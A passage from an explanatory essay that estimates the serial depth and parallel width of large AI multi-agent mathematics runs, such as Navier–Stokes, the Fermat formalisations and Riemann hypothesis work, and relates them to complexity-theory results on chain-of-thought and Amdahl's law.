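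The same issue arises with the zeta function result, which four other papers in the release cite. An average of three hours per result counts the work in each run separately, so it does not show how much of it began from something the model had already proved.

### November and December 2026

In late October, OpenAI released three more results, on harmonic analysis, computational complexity and quantum field theory. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says that outside experts would organise groups to study them. A manuscript may well be raw material for a mathematician who wants to understand a proof. A study of serial depth would need the text of all the threads and the links between them, because the manuscript is only the end product.

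In a November project, a person worked with the model throughout. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes working with GPT-6 Astra on a possible way to define the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points. The model helped turn an idea into a detailed proof. In work like this, a person may think for a day between two messages and return with a correction that changes everything after it. Token counts then leave out the human's part in reaching the proof, and the project takes longer than the model's running time.

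In December, an unnamed internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It found a space that has the same topology as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but is not smoothly equivalent to it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers and a Lean proof of the central statement, but does not give the number of agents, hours or tokens used.

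The December work contained at least two lines of argument for the same conclusion, which is a small clue to how it was structured. The main paper distinguishes the new spaces from the ordinary sphere with a quantity derived from Khovanov homology, a tool first developed to study knots, while the Lean proof counts objects called nonabelian monopoles. In August, by contrast, the model had translated its existing arguments into Lean. The two December arguments may have come from separate threads running side by side, or the model may have found the second after finishing the first, when it needed a proof that was easier to formalise.

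## How were runs with hundreds or thousands of agents organised?

A month before OpenAI released its 372 mostly single-agent results, it had about 10,000 agents working on one problem, the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Anthropic has described two teams that each wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one with a few dozen agents and the other with 1,000. It has also described a smaller team that worked on the Riemann hypothesis. In runs of this size, W is always much larger than D. How far the agents could build on one another's work depended on how the developers grouped them, what the agents shared and when a person stepped in.

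### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

For about ninety years nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a breakdown is possible. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while its total energy stays finite.

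The run went through these steps:

1. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They started agents on all the open ones and on some other problems, using an internal model that was still in training.
2. They divided the agents into groups whose members could send one another messages. Some groups received versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, which ask for a proof that flows stay smooth. Others received versions C and D, which ask for a proof that a flow can break down.
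3. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem, the same question for the Euler equations. These leave out viscosity, the internal friction that smooths a fluid's motion. The agents proved that an Euler flow can break down even without an outside force.
4. Staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler result in their prompts.
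5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After some time they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them.
6. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such prompts found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.
7. GPT-6 Astra, a different model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

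This is closest to run (e) in the earlier examples, except that people decided when to pool results and what to try next. Assigning the versions to separate groups let some agents look for a breakdown from the start, without first deciding whether one was likely. The tokens that the other groups spent on A and B count towards W, but they lengthen the path to the proof only if the Codex summaries passed on something useful from that work.

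Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The most consequential human decision was probably to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. After the agents produced the Euler result, people judged what it meant for Navier–Stokes and moved computing power to that problem.

The rumour also mattered, because a team has more reason to keep going if it believes a solution exists. It turned out to be about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out.

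During the run, staff also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available. OpenAI does not say when, so the proof may be due as much to the better model as to the hours of work before the switch.

### How wide was the run?

According to OpenAI, the agents used about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages in solving Navier–Stokes. If the tokens were divided equally among 10,000 agents, each would have written about 13 million, or an average of about 41 a second over 88 hours.

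At an assumed 100 tokens a second, one thread produces 31.7 million tokens in 88 hours, so D is at most 31.7 million. The average width, W/D, is therefore at least 130 billion ÷ 31.7 million, or about 4,100.

This estimate depends on the assumed speed, but not on the number of agents or how evenly they shared the work. At 50 tokens a second the minimum width would be about 8,200, and at 200 it would be about 2,050. The estimate also assumes that all 130 billion tokens were used in the 88 hours. If the total includes the Lean work, the relevant time is 105 hours and the minimum width falls to about 3,400.

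The Euler result took about 50 hours, so if the Euler agents were part of the same launch, at most about 38 hours remained for work that used it. If all 10,000 agents had started on Navier–Stokes only then, each would have had to write about 95 tokens a second without pausing to reach a total of 130 billion. That is close to the assumed maximum of 100, and agents have to pause to run code and read messages. Either many agents were already working on Navier–Stokes before the Euler result, or agents could write faster than 100 tokens a second.

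The Euler run produced at most 1.8 billion tokens (100 agents writing 100 tokens a second for 50 hours), or 1.4% of the Navier–Stokes total. But its longest path could have reached 18 million tokens, compared with at most 13.7 million in the remaining 38 hours. If the final proof built on the Euler argument, more than half of the longest path may lie in the work of those hundred agents.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages, an average of 270 each, or one for every 48,000 tokens. If they all sent the same number, each sent one about every twenty minutes. This gives some idea of how closely they worked together. Each message is a possible arrow in the graph of the run, but many may have had no effect on the recipient's work.

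OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). 130 billion tokens would cost $3.9 million at the $30 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it attempted, so more than half of them went to problems other than Navier–Stokes.

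### A shared graph for Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised a proof of it, writing it out in full in Lean. Anthropic reports that this took 11 days and about six billion output tokens. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

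The first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Without a shared record, they also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University group whose members built the platform the agents used next.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* why it works badly to have many agents fill in the gaps of a large proof in a shared set of files. A change to one lemma forces Lean to recompile the files that depend on it, and agents editing the same files get in one another's way. If a person or a coordinating agent has to approve every change, the changes wait in a queue.

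The Prove2Me platform keeps each theorem's statement separate from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement after publication. An agent can prove a theorem by using other statements on the platform, including unproved ones. Lean checks that the theorem follows from them, and each unproved statement becomes a task that any agent can take up. Once agents have proved all of these statements, the platform automatically marks the original theorem as proved.

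Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. It concerns how connected a set of corners of a high-dimensional cube must be if the set contains more than half of them. One short proof derives the theorem from three main lemmas and a small auxiliary one. An agent can work on a lemma about the eigenvalues of a matrix without downloading the main theorem or knowing how work on the other lemmas is going.

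This arrangement can make serial depth (D) much smaller than the logical length of a proof. The Fermat run used an average of about 200,000 output tokens per theorem (6 billion ÷ 29,500). Suppose ten lemmas each take that many tokens to prove, and each relies on the one before. If every agent waits for the previous lemma, D is 2 million tokens. If someone first writes down all ten statements, ten agents can prove them at the same time, and D for the same finished proof is 200,000 tokens plus those needed to formulate the statements.

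The saving disappears if one of the statements is wrong. During the Sensitivity Conjecture project, an agent used a lemma that lacked a condition for a boundary case. A second agent later disproved the lemma, and the first had to correct it before that part of the proof could be completed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true as written before work on it started. These checks caught several false statements early.

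The graph also served as a memory outside the threads. At 100 tokens a second, one thread would fill a million-token context window about 95 times in 11 days, but an agent that had lost its earlier text could still check the graph to see which statements needed a proof. The lemma libraries described earlier serve a similar purpose for a single restarted chain.

People wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher whose Columbia group developed Prove2Me, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking for one of the main supporting theorems soon. The agents' own forecasts were unreliable. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for that theorem would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

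### A second proof with 1,000 agents

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second formalisation of the theorem. A team of 1,000 agents finished it in 28.7 hours using about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first formalisation used. The new proof was one-seventh as long as the first. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up the published version.

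They also worked without Prove2Me. Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements, made up of the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. One agent was the lead, told to split up the problem and assign the parts. The other 999 were helpers, told to expect work from the lead and ask it about unclear tasks. Beyond these roles, the agents had to organise themselves.

Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. The agents coordinated through a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. Such a database can process many simultaneous changes without mixing them up, so it can prevent two agents from claiming the same task. Each agent wrote its proofs on its own branch in Git, a system for managing versions of files, and submitted them to a shared main branch, where a grader checked them.

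Prove2Me itself records the links between statements, so any agent can find an unproved piece that is ready to work on. In the second run, the agents had to keep such a record themselves, which gave them more freedom but made the quality of their notes more important. Starting a thread from a vague note in the database causes the same difficulty as starting one from a poor summary.

The following table applies the assumed maximum of 100 tokens a second to all three large runs.

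| Run | Agents | Hours | W | D at most | W/D at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 | 130 billion | 32 million | 4,100 |
| Fermat, first run | dozens | 264 | 6 billion | 95 million | 63 |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 | 2 billion | 10 million | 190 |

The second Fermat run was about nine times as fast as the first because it used about a third as many tokens and wrote them about three times as fast, at about 19,400 a second across the whole team instead of 6,300. The second team had perhaps fifteen to forty times as many agents, depending on how many "dozens" the first team had, so writing speed grew much less than the number of agents. Each of the 1,000 agents wrote only 19 tokens a second on average. They may have spent much of the time waiting for Lean, for the lead or for a task they could start.

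Several differences between the runs make it impossible to say how much of the speed-up came from using more agents:

- The second team ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The first used a research model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1.
- The second team started with 47 proved lemmas from the first formalisation, as well as the milestones and their definitions. The first team had to write most of its own intermediate statements, although it adapted 106 files from earlier Lean projects.
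- The tools differed, with Git and a general-purpose database replacing Prove2Me.
- A researcher occasionally steered the first run. In the second, the software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left and encouraged it to continue.

The newer model and the supplied lemmas could both explain why the second team needed fewer tokens. Isolating the effect of team size would take two runs with the same model, lemmas and tools, one with dozens of agents and one with 1,000.

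Six agents on Prove2Me formalised a textbook in 151,000 lines of Lean over 13 days. An earlier system by other researchers had used 30,000 agents to produce 130,000 lines for a different textbook in 7 days. The six agents also ran newer models, and Chen and colleagues, who made the comparison, say they cannot separate the effect of the models from that of Prove2Me using their data. The number of agents is also a poor measure of how much work a system does, because one agent may run for a few minutes and another for days.

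### Known proofs and new ones

Formalising a known proof is well suited to a large team because much of the plan exists before the work begins. The first Fermat team followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's published exposition of Wiles's argument. The exposition laid out the major theorems and how they fitted together, but the agents still had to fill many gaps, and sometimes had to find another route when the standard one was hard to express in Lean.

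Other projects also suggest that this kind of work can now be done on a very large scale. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof covers tens of thousands of pages. Independent experts were satisfied with the result. They had been much less satisfied with Meta's formalisation of 26 textbooks in May 2026, which contained many errors. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the one in the textbook.

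When no proof is known, nobody can be sure which lemmas are worth proving. Agents can still explore in parallel, but most of what they find may be of no use. In the first Fermat run, about 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems the agents proved (97%) became part of the final proof. This count leaves out failed proof attempts, so it overstates the run's efficiency. Even so, the run contrasts sharply with a search for new results on the Riemann hypothesis in which, according to Anthropic's record, only 2 of about 60 agents contributed the core ideas.

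### The Riemann hypothesis

That search, which came before Anthropic's work on the hypothesis, did not prove it. The hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, the ones in the strip described earlier, lie on the strip's central line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased Claude model raised the proven minimum share of zeros on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The work used 31 million output tokens over two sessions, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. That is about a four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total.

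Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* gives an unusually complete account of how the agents depended on one another. Claude wrote it from the logs, without human editing. In the first session, about 1,000 short-lived agents proposed ideas and tried to refute them. They left a list of 106 ideas that had survived their tests, but none was a partial proof. The second session used the list only to tell new agents what not to repeat, and no part of the final argument came from the list.

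The second session was a single 54-hour conversation between a person and a coordinating thread. The coordinator did almost no mathematics. It launched 60 subagents, of which 58 ran, and gave each one a written brief with a target, a list of earlier reports to read and usually a forecast of the outcome. A subagent could see only its brief and the files named there. Thirty of the 60 attempted the hypothesis but failed or produced nothing that the final paper used, and 13 checked other agents' claims.

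The result grew out of a failed attempt. A subagent trying to construct a certain mathematical object found that a quantity that needed to be positive was often negative. The coordinator did not use this finding for twelve hours, until the person asked for more ideas. It then briefed a new subagent to use the negative values to count zeros off the line. Within three and a half hours, the new subagent found that this would not work, but that counting zeros on the line instead showed that at least half of them lie there.

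The coordinator expected this claim to be wrong and sent it to three referees, who could not see one another's reports. One found a gap and proposed a repair. After the person asked the coordinator to "push it to 2/3", it briefed another subagent, which proved the key lemma in about three hours. A connection error stopped that run while the subagent was writing up the proof. The coordinator checked the unfinished text and resumed the run, and eleven minutes later the subagent reached 2/3.

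It took about 38 hours to get from the opening instruction to the final draft. The two subagents that found the core arguments worked for less than seven of those hours. At 100 tokens a second, they could have written at most about 2.4 million tokens between them. Much of the remaining time was spent on earlier attempts, checking and writing, or on waiting for the coordinator to follow up a result.

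The three-hour run that directly produced the lemma included "a 91-minute silent think", according to the account. If that was one thread writing 100 tokens a second, it produced about 546,000 tokens without interruption. Few such long, unbroken stretches of reasoning inside a larger run have been documented.

Much less is known about how Claude worked on the proof of the full hypothesis, which Alpöge released on 20 November. Anthropic did not expect the techniques from August to lead to such a proof, and the new argument takes a different approach. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

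The statement describes who contributed which ideas but not how many agents, tokens or hours the work took. Its timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, 41 days that include Alpöge's own thinking and any pauses. The timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced. If the proof uses that result, it also depends on a run by another company's model.

The proof's length roughly indicates the scale of the work. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper, and that independent mathematicians verified them with several proof-checking programs. The two Fermat runs used about 460 and 1,080 output tokens per line. At those rates, 17 million lines would take between 8 and 18 billion tokens. Writing that many in 41 days, at 100 tokens a second per thread, would require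 at least 22 to 52 threads running continuously.

This estimate covers only the writing of the Lean proof, and some of the lines may be automatically generated boilerplate, as in the first Fermat proof. It is also a poor indication of how much reasoning the discovery required. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later said he had deliberately let the proof grow very long and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

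## Which mathematical work needs long serial reasoning?

Runs with thousands of agents show that a lot of mathematical work can be done in parallel, but not that all of it can. Extra threads don't help when each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, though in other calculations the steps hardly depend on one another. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory and hardware they require, has exact results about this difference. Most of them concern problems much simpler than research mathematics, such as finding a route through a network.

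### What a model can compute between two tokens

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer works on all the text in view at once and passes its results to the next. Within a layer, most of the work is adding up long lists of numbers, which takes few steps that must wait for earlier ones. A computer can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on.

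*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives an approximate formula for the number of dependent steps in one pass through a standard transformer:

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) and S is the length of the text in tokens. For 96 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32,768 tokens, the result is 96 × (48 + 15 + 17), or 7,680. Doubling the width adds only 384 steps, so a model can become much larger without becoming much deeper. No open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000.

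Writing removes this limit, because the model runs through all its layers again for every token it writes. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for a 96-layer model to process 32,768 tokens. During training, the model processes all the tokens at once, which takes 96 sequential steps, one per layer. Generating the same text one token at a time takes 96 × 32,768, or 3,145,728, sequential steps.

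Some newer designs add depth without writing more tokens. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times per token, and a latent-reasoning model passes strings of numbers, instead of words, from one pass to the next. Token counts understate the serial work these models do. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computation graphs of its current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4's. If so, written tokens are still the main source of serial steps in OpenAI's long runs.

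### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it may write before answering. The table shows the results for a problem stated in n tokens.

| Tokens written | If n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in the class TC⁰ |
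| About log n | About 10 | At most, problems that need very little memory |
| About n | About 1,000 | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² | About 1 million | Exactly the problems in the class P |

TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel stages, however long the input, without an enormous number of components. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. The first row comes from earlier work. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

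Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that writes T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T logic gates. For each token, the model looks up the values of a gate's two inputs, computes the gate's output and writes it down. Every later gate can then use that value.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks of this kind. In one, the models had to apply a long series of rearrangements to five objects. Without a chain of thought, their accuracy was usually about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. The researchers also used the intermediate results as extra training targets without letting the model read them back. This model had the same information to learn from, but did worse than one that wrote the results down and used them.

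These theorems rest on several assumptions:

- Merrill and Sabharwal's model of attention is idealised, and their constructions need small changes to the standard transformer. The precision of its numbers also has to grow slowly with the length of the text.
- Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each length of input.
- The claim that written steps make a real difference depends on conjectures in complexity theory, for example that some problems in P lie outside TC⁰. Most experts believed these conjectures, but nobody had proved them when the two works appeared.
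- Both works show that suitable settings of the model's parameters exist, not that training will find them.

### Why many short chains can fail together

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares a long chain with many short ones, whereas the results so far compare it with a single short one. The model receives a list of links between numbered points, and the links form two separate networks of identical shape. It also receives a starting point and one possible destination in each network, and has to decide which destination is connected to the start.

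Their first theorem covers the most extreme case, where each parallel chain is limited to a constant length. A single chain whose length is a fixed power of the network's size can always solve the task. But on some networks, a majority vote over constant-length chains does hardly better than a coin flip, even when the number of chains grows as a power of the network's size. Each short chain is a shallow computation, and counting the votes adds only one more shallow stage, so a TC⁰ circuit can carry out the whole procedure. The proof assumes that no such circuit can solve this kind of network problem.

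For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues used a simplified model in which each step of reasoning looks up the neighbours of one point. Suppose both networks are simple paths of 100 points. Following the path from the start takes at most 99 lookups. With 49 or fewer, any method is right exactly half the time. There is always a place where it has not looked up either of two consecutive points on either path, so the two paths could swap their remaining parts there without changing the result of any lookup it made.

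Short attempts therefore all fail because none of them can obtain the information it needs. Even with a thousand attempts, each answer is a coin flip, so a majority vote is no more accurate than a single attempt.

This can happen even when a chain is long enough to reach the destination, as in a harder network called a bridge graph. At each junction the model has to choose between a short route and a long route to the next junction, and it can't tell in advance which is shorter. A chain could take the short route every time by luck, but the chance shrinks exponentially with the number of junctions.

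The theorem for these networks implies that, with 1,000 junctions, a chain 2.2 times as long as the shortest route succeeds more than 99% of the time, while one 1.35 times as long succeeds at most 50.06% of the time. Even if every shorter chain did as well as this limit allows, a majority vote would need about 150,000 independent chains to be right two-thirds of the time. With 2,000 junctions, it would need nearly 500 billion.

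The experiments followed the same pattern. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on bridge graphs that also had dead ends. Some models learned from examples of the shortest route to the destination, and others from examples of a full search, including wrong turns. On graphs with five junctions, the full-search model always found a valid route and the shortest-route model never did. The shortest-route model could not identify the right branch, and it could not backtrack after a wrong turn.

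A random search takes the shortest route through five junctions with probability 1/(3 × 4⁴), or 1 in 768. A system that could check each route would need about 530 attempts for an even chance of finding the shortest one. For ten junctions, by the same formula, it would need about 545,000 attempts.

The researchers saw a similar pattern in three open models with 32 billion parameters. These models needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they spent many of those tokens describing their approach. Voting helped only once the chains were long enough to make progress. Beyond that point, extra length brought smaller gains, and Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that adding threads can then be a better use of computing power. They also acknowledge that they have no direct theoretical proof for their lookup model.

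The theorem applies only to attempts that share no results. Threads that exchange results can solve the path problem in a few rounds. In the first round, a separate thread for each point finds the points two steps away in each direction. In the next, it combines its result with those of the threads at those points to find the points four steps away. The distance doubles each round, so ten rounds cover more than 1,000 points, which would take a single chain about 1,000 dependent lookups. Independent threads, as in run (b), fail on this problem, but rounds of threads, as in run (e), solve it with a much smaller D than a single chain.

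### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

For some problems, even threads that cooperate may not help much. Liu and colleagues call a problem "parallel" if a circuit of manageable size can solve it in a number of stages that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. They call all other problems "inherently serial". By this definition, the network task above is parallel. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation.

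The standard example of a serial problem is working out the output of a large circuit of logic gates. Each gate is easy to evaluate once its inputs are known, but no one knows a general way to skip ahead to the later gates. Every problem in P can be translated into this one, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for every other problem in P. Most complexity theorists think no such method exists.

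Liu and colleagues argue that mathematical questions probably belong in this category too. A school word problem can be drawn as a graph of quantities in which, for example, the price of a ticket determines the cost for a family, which determines the change from a banknote. Computing these quantities resembles evaluating a circuit with arithmetic operations in place of logic gates, a task that is inherently serial in general. They suggest the same is likely true of contest problems, which have the added difficulty of finding the right approach.

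The last step of the argument is the weakest. Finding an approach may be hard because there are many possible approaches, and separate threads can try those. The same objection applies to Liu and colleagues' comparison of easy Sudoku puzzles, in which a solver can fill many squares independently, with hard ones, in which each square depends on the others. Nine people could work on a hard puzzle at once, each starting with a different digit in the same square. Eight of them would do useless work, but the group may finish sooner than one person would.

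### Searches that can be split

Some famous results came from searches of this kind. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that it takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find a counterexample with four:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone can check in a few minutes that the two sides of the equation both equal 61,917,364,224. Finding the equation meant testing a very large number of combinations, but no test depended on another, so 144 computers could each take one possible value for the right-hand side. The total work would stay the same, but the longest chain of dependent steps would shrink to the work of the slowest computer.

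Many other parts of mathematical work can be divided this way. In a proof by cases, each thread can take a different case. A mathematician who doesn't know which of fifty lemmas is true can have all fifty tested at once. A construction like the one that disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture may be hard to find but much easier to check.

The class NP consists of problems whose solutions are quick to check. One of the hardest is deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a chain whose length is a fixed power of the input's length can solve only problems in P. Unless P equals NP, such a chain cannot find short proofs in general. Liu and colleagues recognise this limit to their hypothesis, noting that for problems harder than P, the main obstacle may be the exponential amount of work rather than its serial order.

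### Amdahl's law

Most real tasks contain some work that can be divided and some that can't. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described how the undivided part limits the benefit of extra processors. If a fraction s of the work is serial and N processors share the rest equally, the speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a proof search would take a single thread 100 hours, of which 10 are serial and the other 90 can be split among any number of threads.

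| Threads | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 19 hours | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9 hours | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.09 hours | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 10.01 hours | 9.99 |

The speed-up can never exceed ten, because the 10 serial hours always remain. Going from 1,000 threads to 10,000 saves about five minutes. Writing tokens twice as fast in the serial part would save five hours.

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work is fixed, which is often untrue of a search for a new proof. A team with 1,000 threads may prefer to keep searching for 90 hours and explore a thousand times as many ideas. The whole effort would still take 100 hours, but it might solve a problem that a single thread would not. The law limits how much sooner a given search can finish, but not how much a wider search can raise the chance of success, which depends on how likely each extra attempt is to work.

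### One proof taken apart

The Prove2Me agents formalised Hao Huang's proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture. The conjecture had been open for about thirty years, but the proof is only a few pages long, short enough to divide into its parts. Each corner of an n-dimensional cube is a string of n zeros and ones, and two corners are neighbours if their strings differ in one place. Huang showed that any set containing more than half the corners has a corner with at least √n neighbours in the set.

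Consider a table with a row and a column for every corner, with 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The key idea is to change some of the 1s to −1 so that multiplying the table by itself gives n along the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. For an ordinary three-dimensional cube, this works if the edges around each face carry an odd number of minus signs. Of the 4,096 ways to put signs on the twelve edges, 128 work. Threads could easily divide up those 4,096 cases, but the hard part was thinking of using signs this way, and that step had no list of cases to divide.

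**The independent lemmas.** The proof needs three facts, none of which depends on the others:

- The vectors (lists of one number per corner) that the signed table multiplies by exactly √n form a space with half the full number of dimensions.
- If the dimensions of two spaces of vectors add up to more than the full number, the spaces have a non-zero vector in common.
- If the table multiplies a non-zero vector by √n, and the vector is zero outside the chosen set, then the corner with the largest entry, ignoring signs, has at least √n neighbours in the set.

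The vectors that are zero outside the chosen set form a space whose dimension is more than half that of the full space. By the second fact, this space shares a non-zero vector with the space in the first fact. Applying the third fact to that vector gives the corner. Each step uses the one before, but there are only three steps.

The finished proof therefore needs very little serial depth, but finding it may have needed much more. Suppose an AI system tries 200 ideas at 9,000 tokens each, proves three lemmas at 50,000 tokens each and spends another 50,000 on the final argument. The total work, W, is 2 million tokens. The serial depth, D, depends on how the system arrives at its ideas.

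| How the 200 ideas arise | D | W/D |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 109,000 | 18 |
| In 20 rounds of ten, each building on the last | 280,000 | 7 |
| One at a time, each building on the last | 1.9 million | 1.05 |

All three runs could end with the same proof. They differ in whether failed ideas help the system find better ones, as a failed idea did in Anthropic's work on the zeros of the zeta function.

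### What large bodies of proof look like

Libraries of computer-checked mathematics record which statements depend on which. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyses the main library for Lean, which contains 308,129 theorems, definitions and other declarations. These form just 84 layers, averaging about 3,700 declarations each, when arranged so that each declaration depends only on those in lower layers. The library's files form more layers than the declarations inside them, so some of the apparent order comes from how people organised the material, not from the logic.

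A single difficult theorem can depend on a much longer chain of results. In *FormaTheoria*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalise part of the classification of finite simple groups, including one of its major results, the Bender–Suzuki theorem. Most of the declarations involved in that theorem are shallow, with 29.4% depending on no others in the project and a median depth of two. The theorem itself has a depth of 458, because it rests on a chain of hundreds of results, each depending on the one before.

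Nie and colleagues also found that, on the results they tested, agents were 4.2 times as fast when they proved statements in parallel wherever the dependencies allowed, instead of one at a time. By Amdahl's law, at most 1/4.2 of that work, or about 24%, was serial. Some of that may have been time spent waiting or coordinating rather than mathematics that had to be done in order.

This is a rare measurement of serial work in advanced mathematics, but it concerns proofs that were already known. The order of a finished proof may also overstate the true serial depth, because agents can work on dependent lemmas at the same time, as they did on Prove2Me. If the discovery depended on learning from failed attempts, which the library does not contain, the true depth may instead be greater.

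### From worst cases to real mathematics

The theorems about serial problems concern the hardest cases of a given type of problem as its size grows without limit. A real conjecture is a single problem of fixed size. Liu and colleagues point out that a parallel method may work for most cases that come up in practice, even when the problem is serial in general.

Mathematicians also look for ways to avoid long calculations. One of Li and colleagues' test problems was to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. Starting from 3 and dividing by 101 gives 3, 9, 81, 97, 16, 54, 88. Each number depends on the one before, so finding the result of 1,000 squarings seems to take 1,000 steps.

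Fermat's little theorem gives a much shorter route. The result is the remainder when 3 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is divided by 101. Because 3¹⁰⁰ leaves remainder 1, only the last two digits of the exponent matter, and these are 76. Since 3⁷⁶ = 3⁶⁴ × 3⁸ × 3⁴, and the sequence above already contains the remainders of all three powers (88, 97 and 81), two multiplications give the answer, 71. Li and colleagues note that their version of the problem does not fully meet the conditions under which researchers believe it to be hard. The usual version divides by a product of two large unknown primes, which prevents this shortcut.

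A model would need a long chain for this problem if it did not know the theorem, but only a short one if it did. The amount of serial reasoning a problem requires therefore depends partly on what the solver already knows. A better-trained model may need less serial reasoning for the same theorem, or may get further with the same amount.

The long-versus-short theorem also has limited relevance to the runs described earlier, because its strongest form concerns chains of constant length, whereas each thread in a large run may write hundreds of thousands of tokens. If a proof needs 200,000 dependent tokens, sixteen threads of 540,000 tokens each are all long enough, and making one of them sixteen times as long may add little. If it needs 2 million, all sixteen will fail unless they can build on one another's work. For most open problems, nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Liu and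 colleagues call for tests that measure performance on real tasks with different mixtures of serial and parallel computation.

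## At equal compute, does one long chain beat many short ones?

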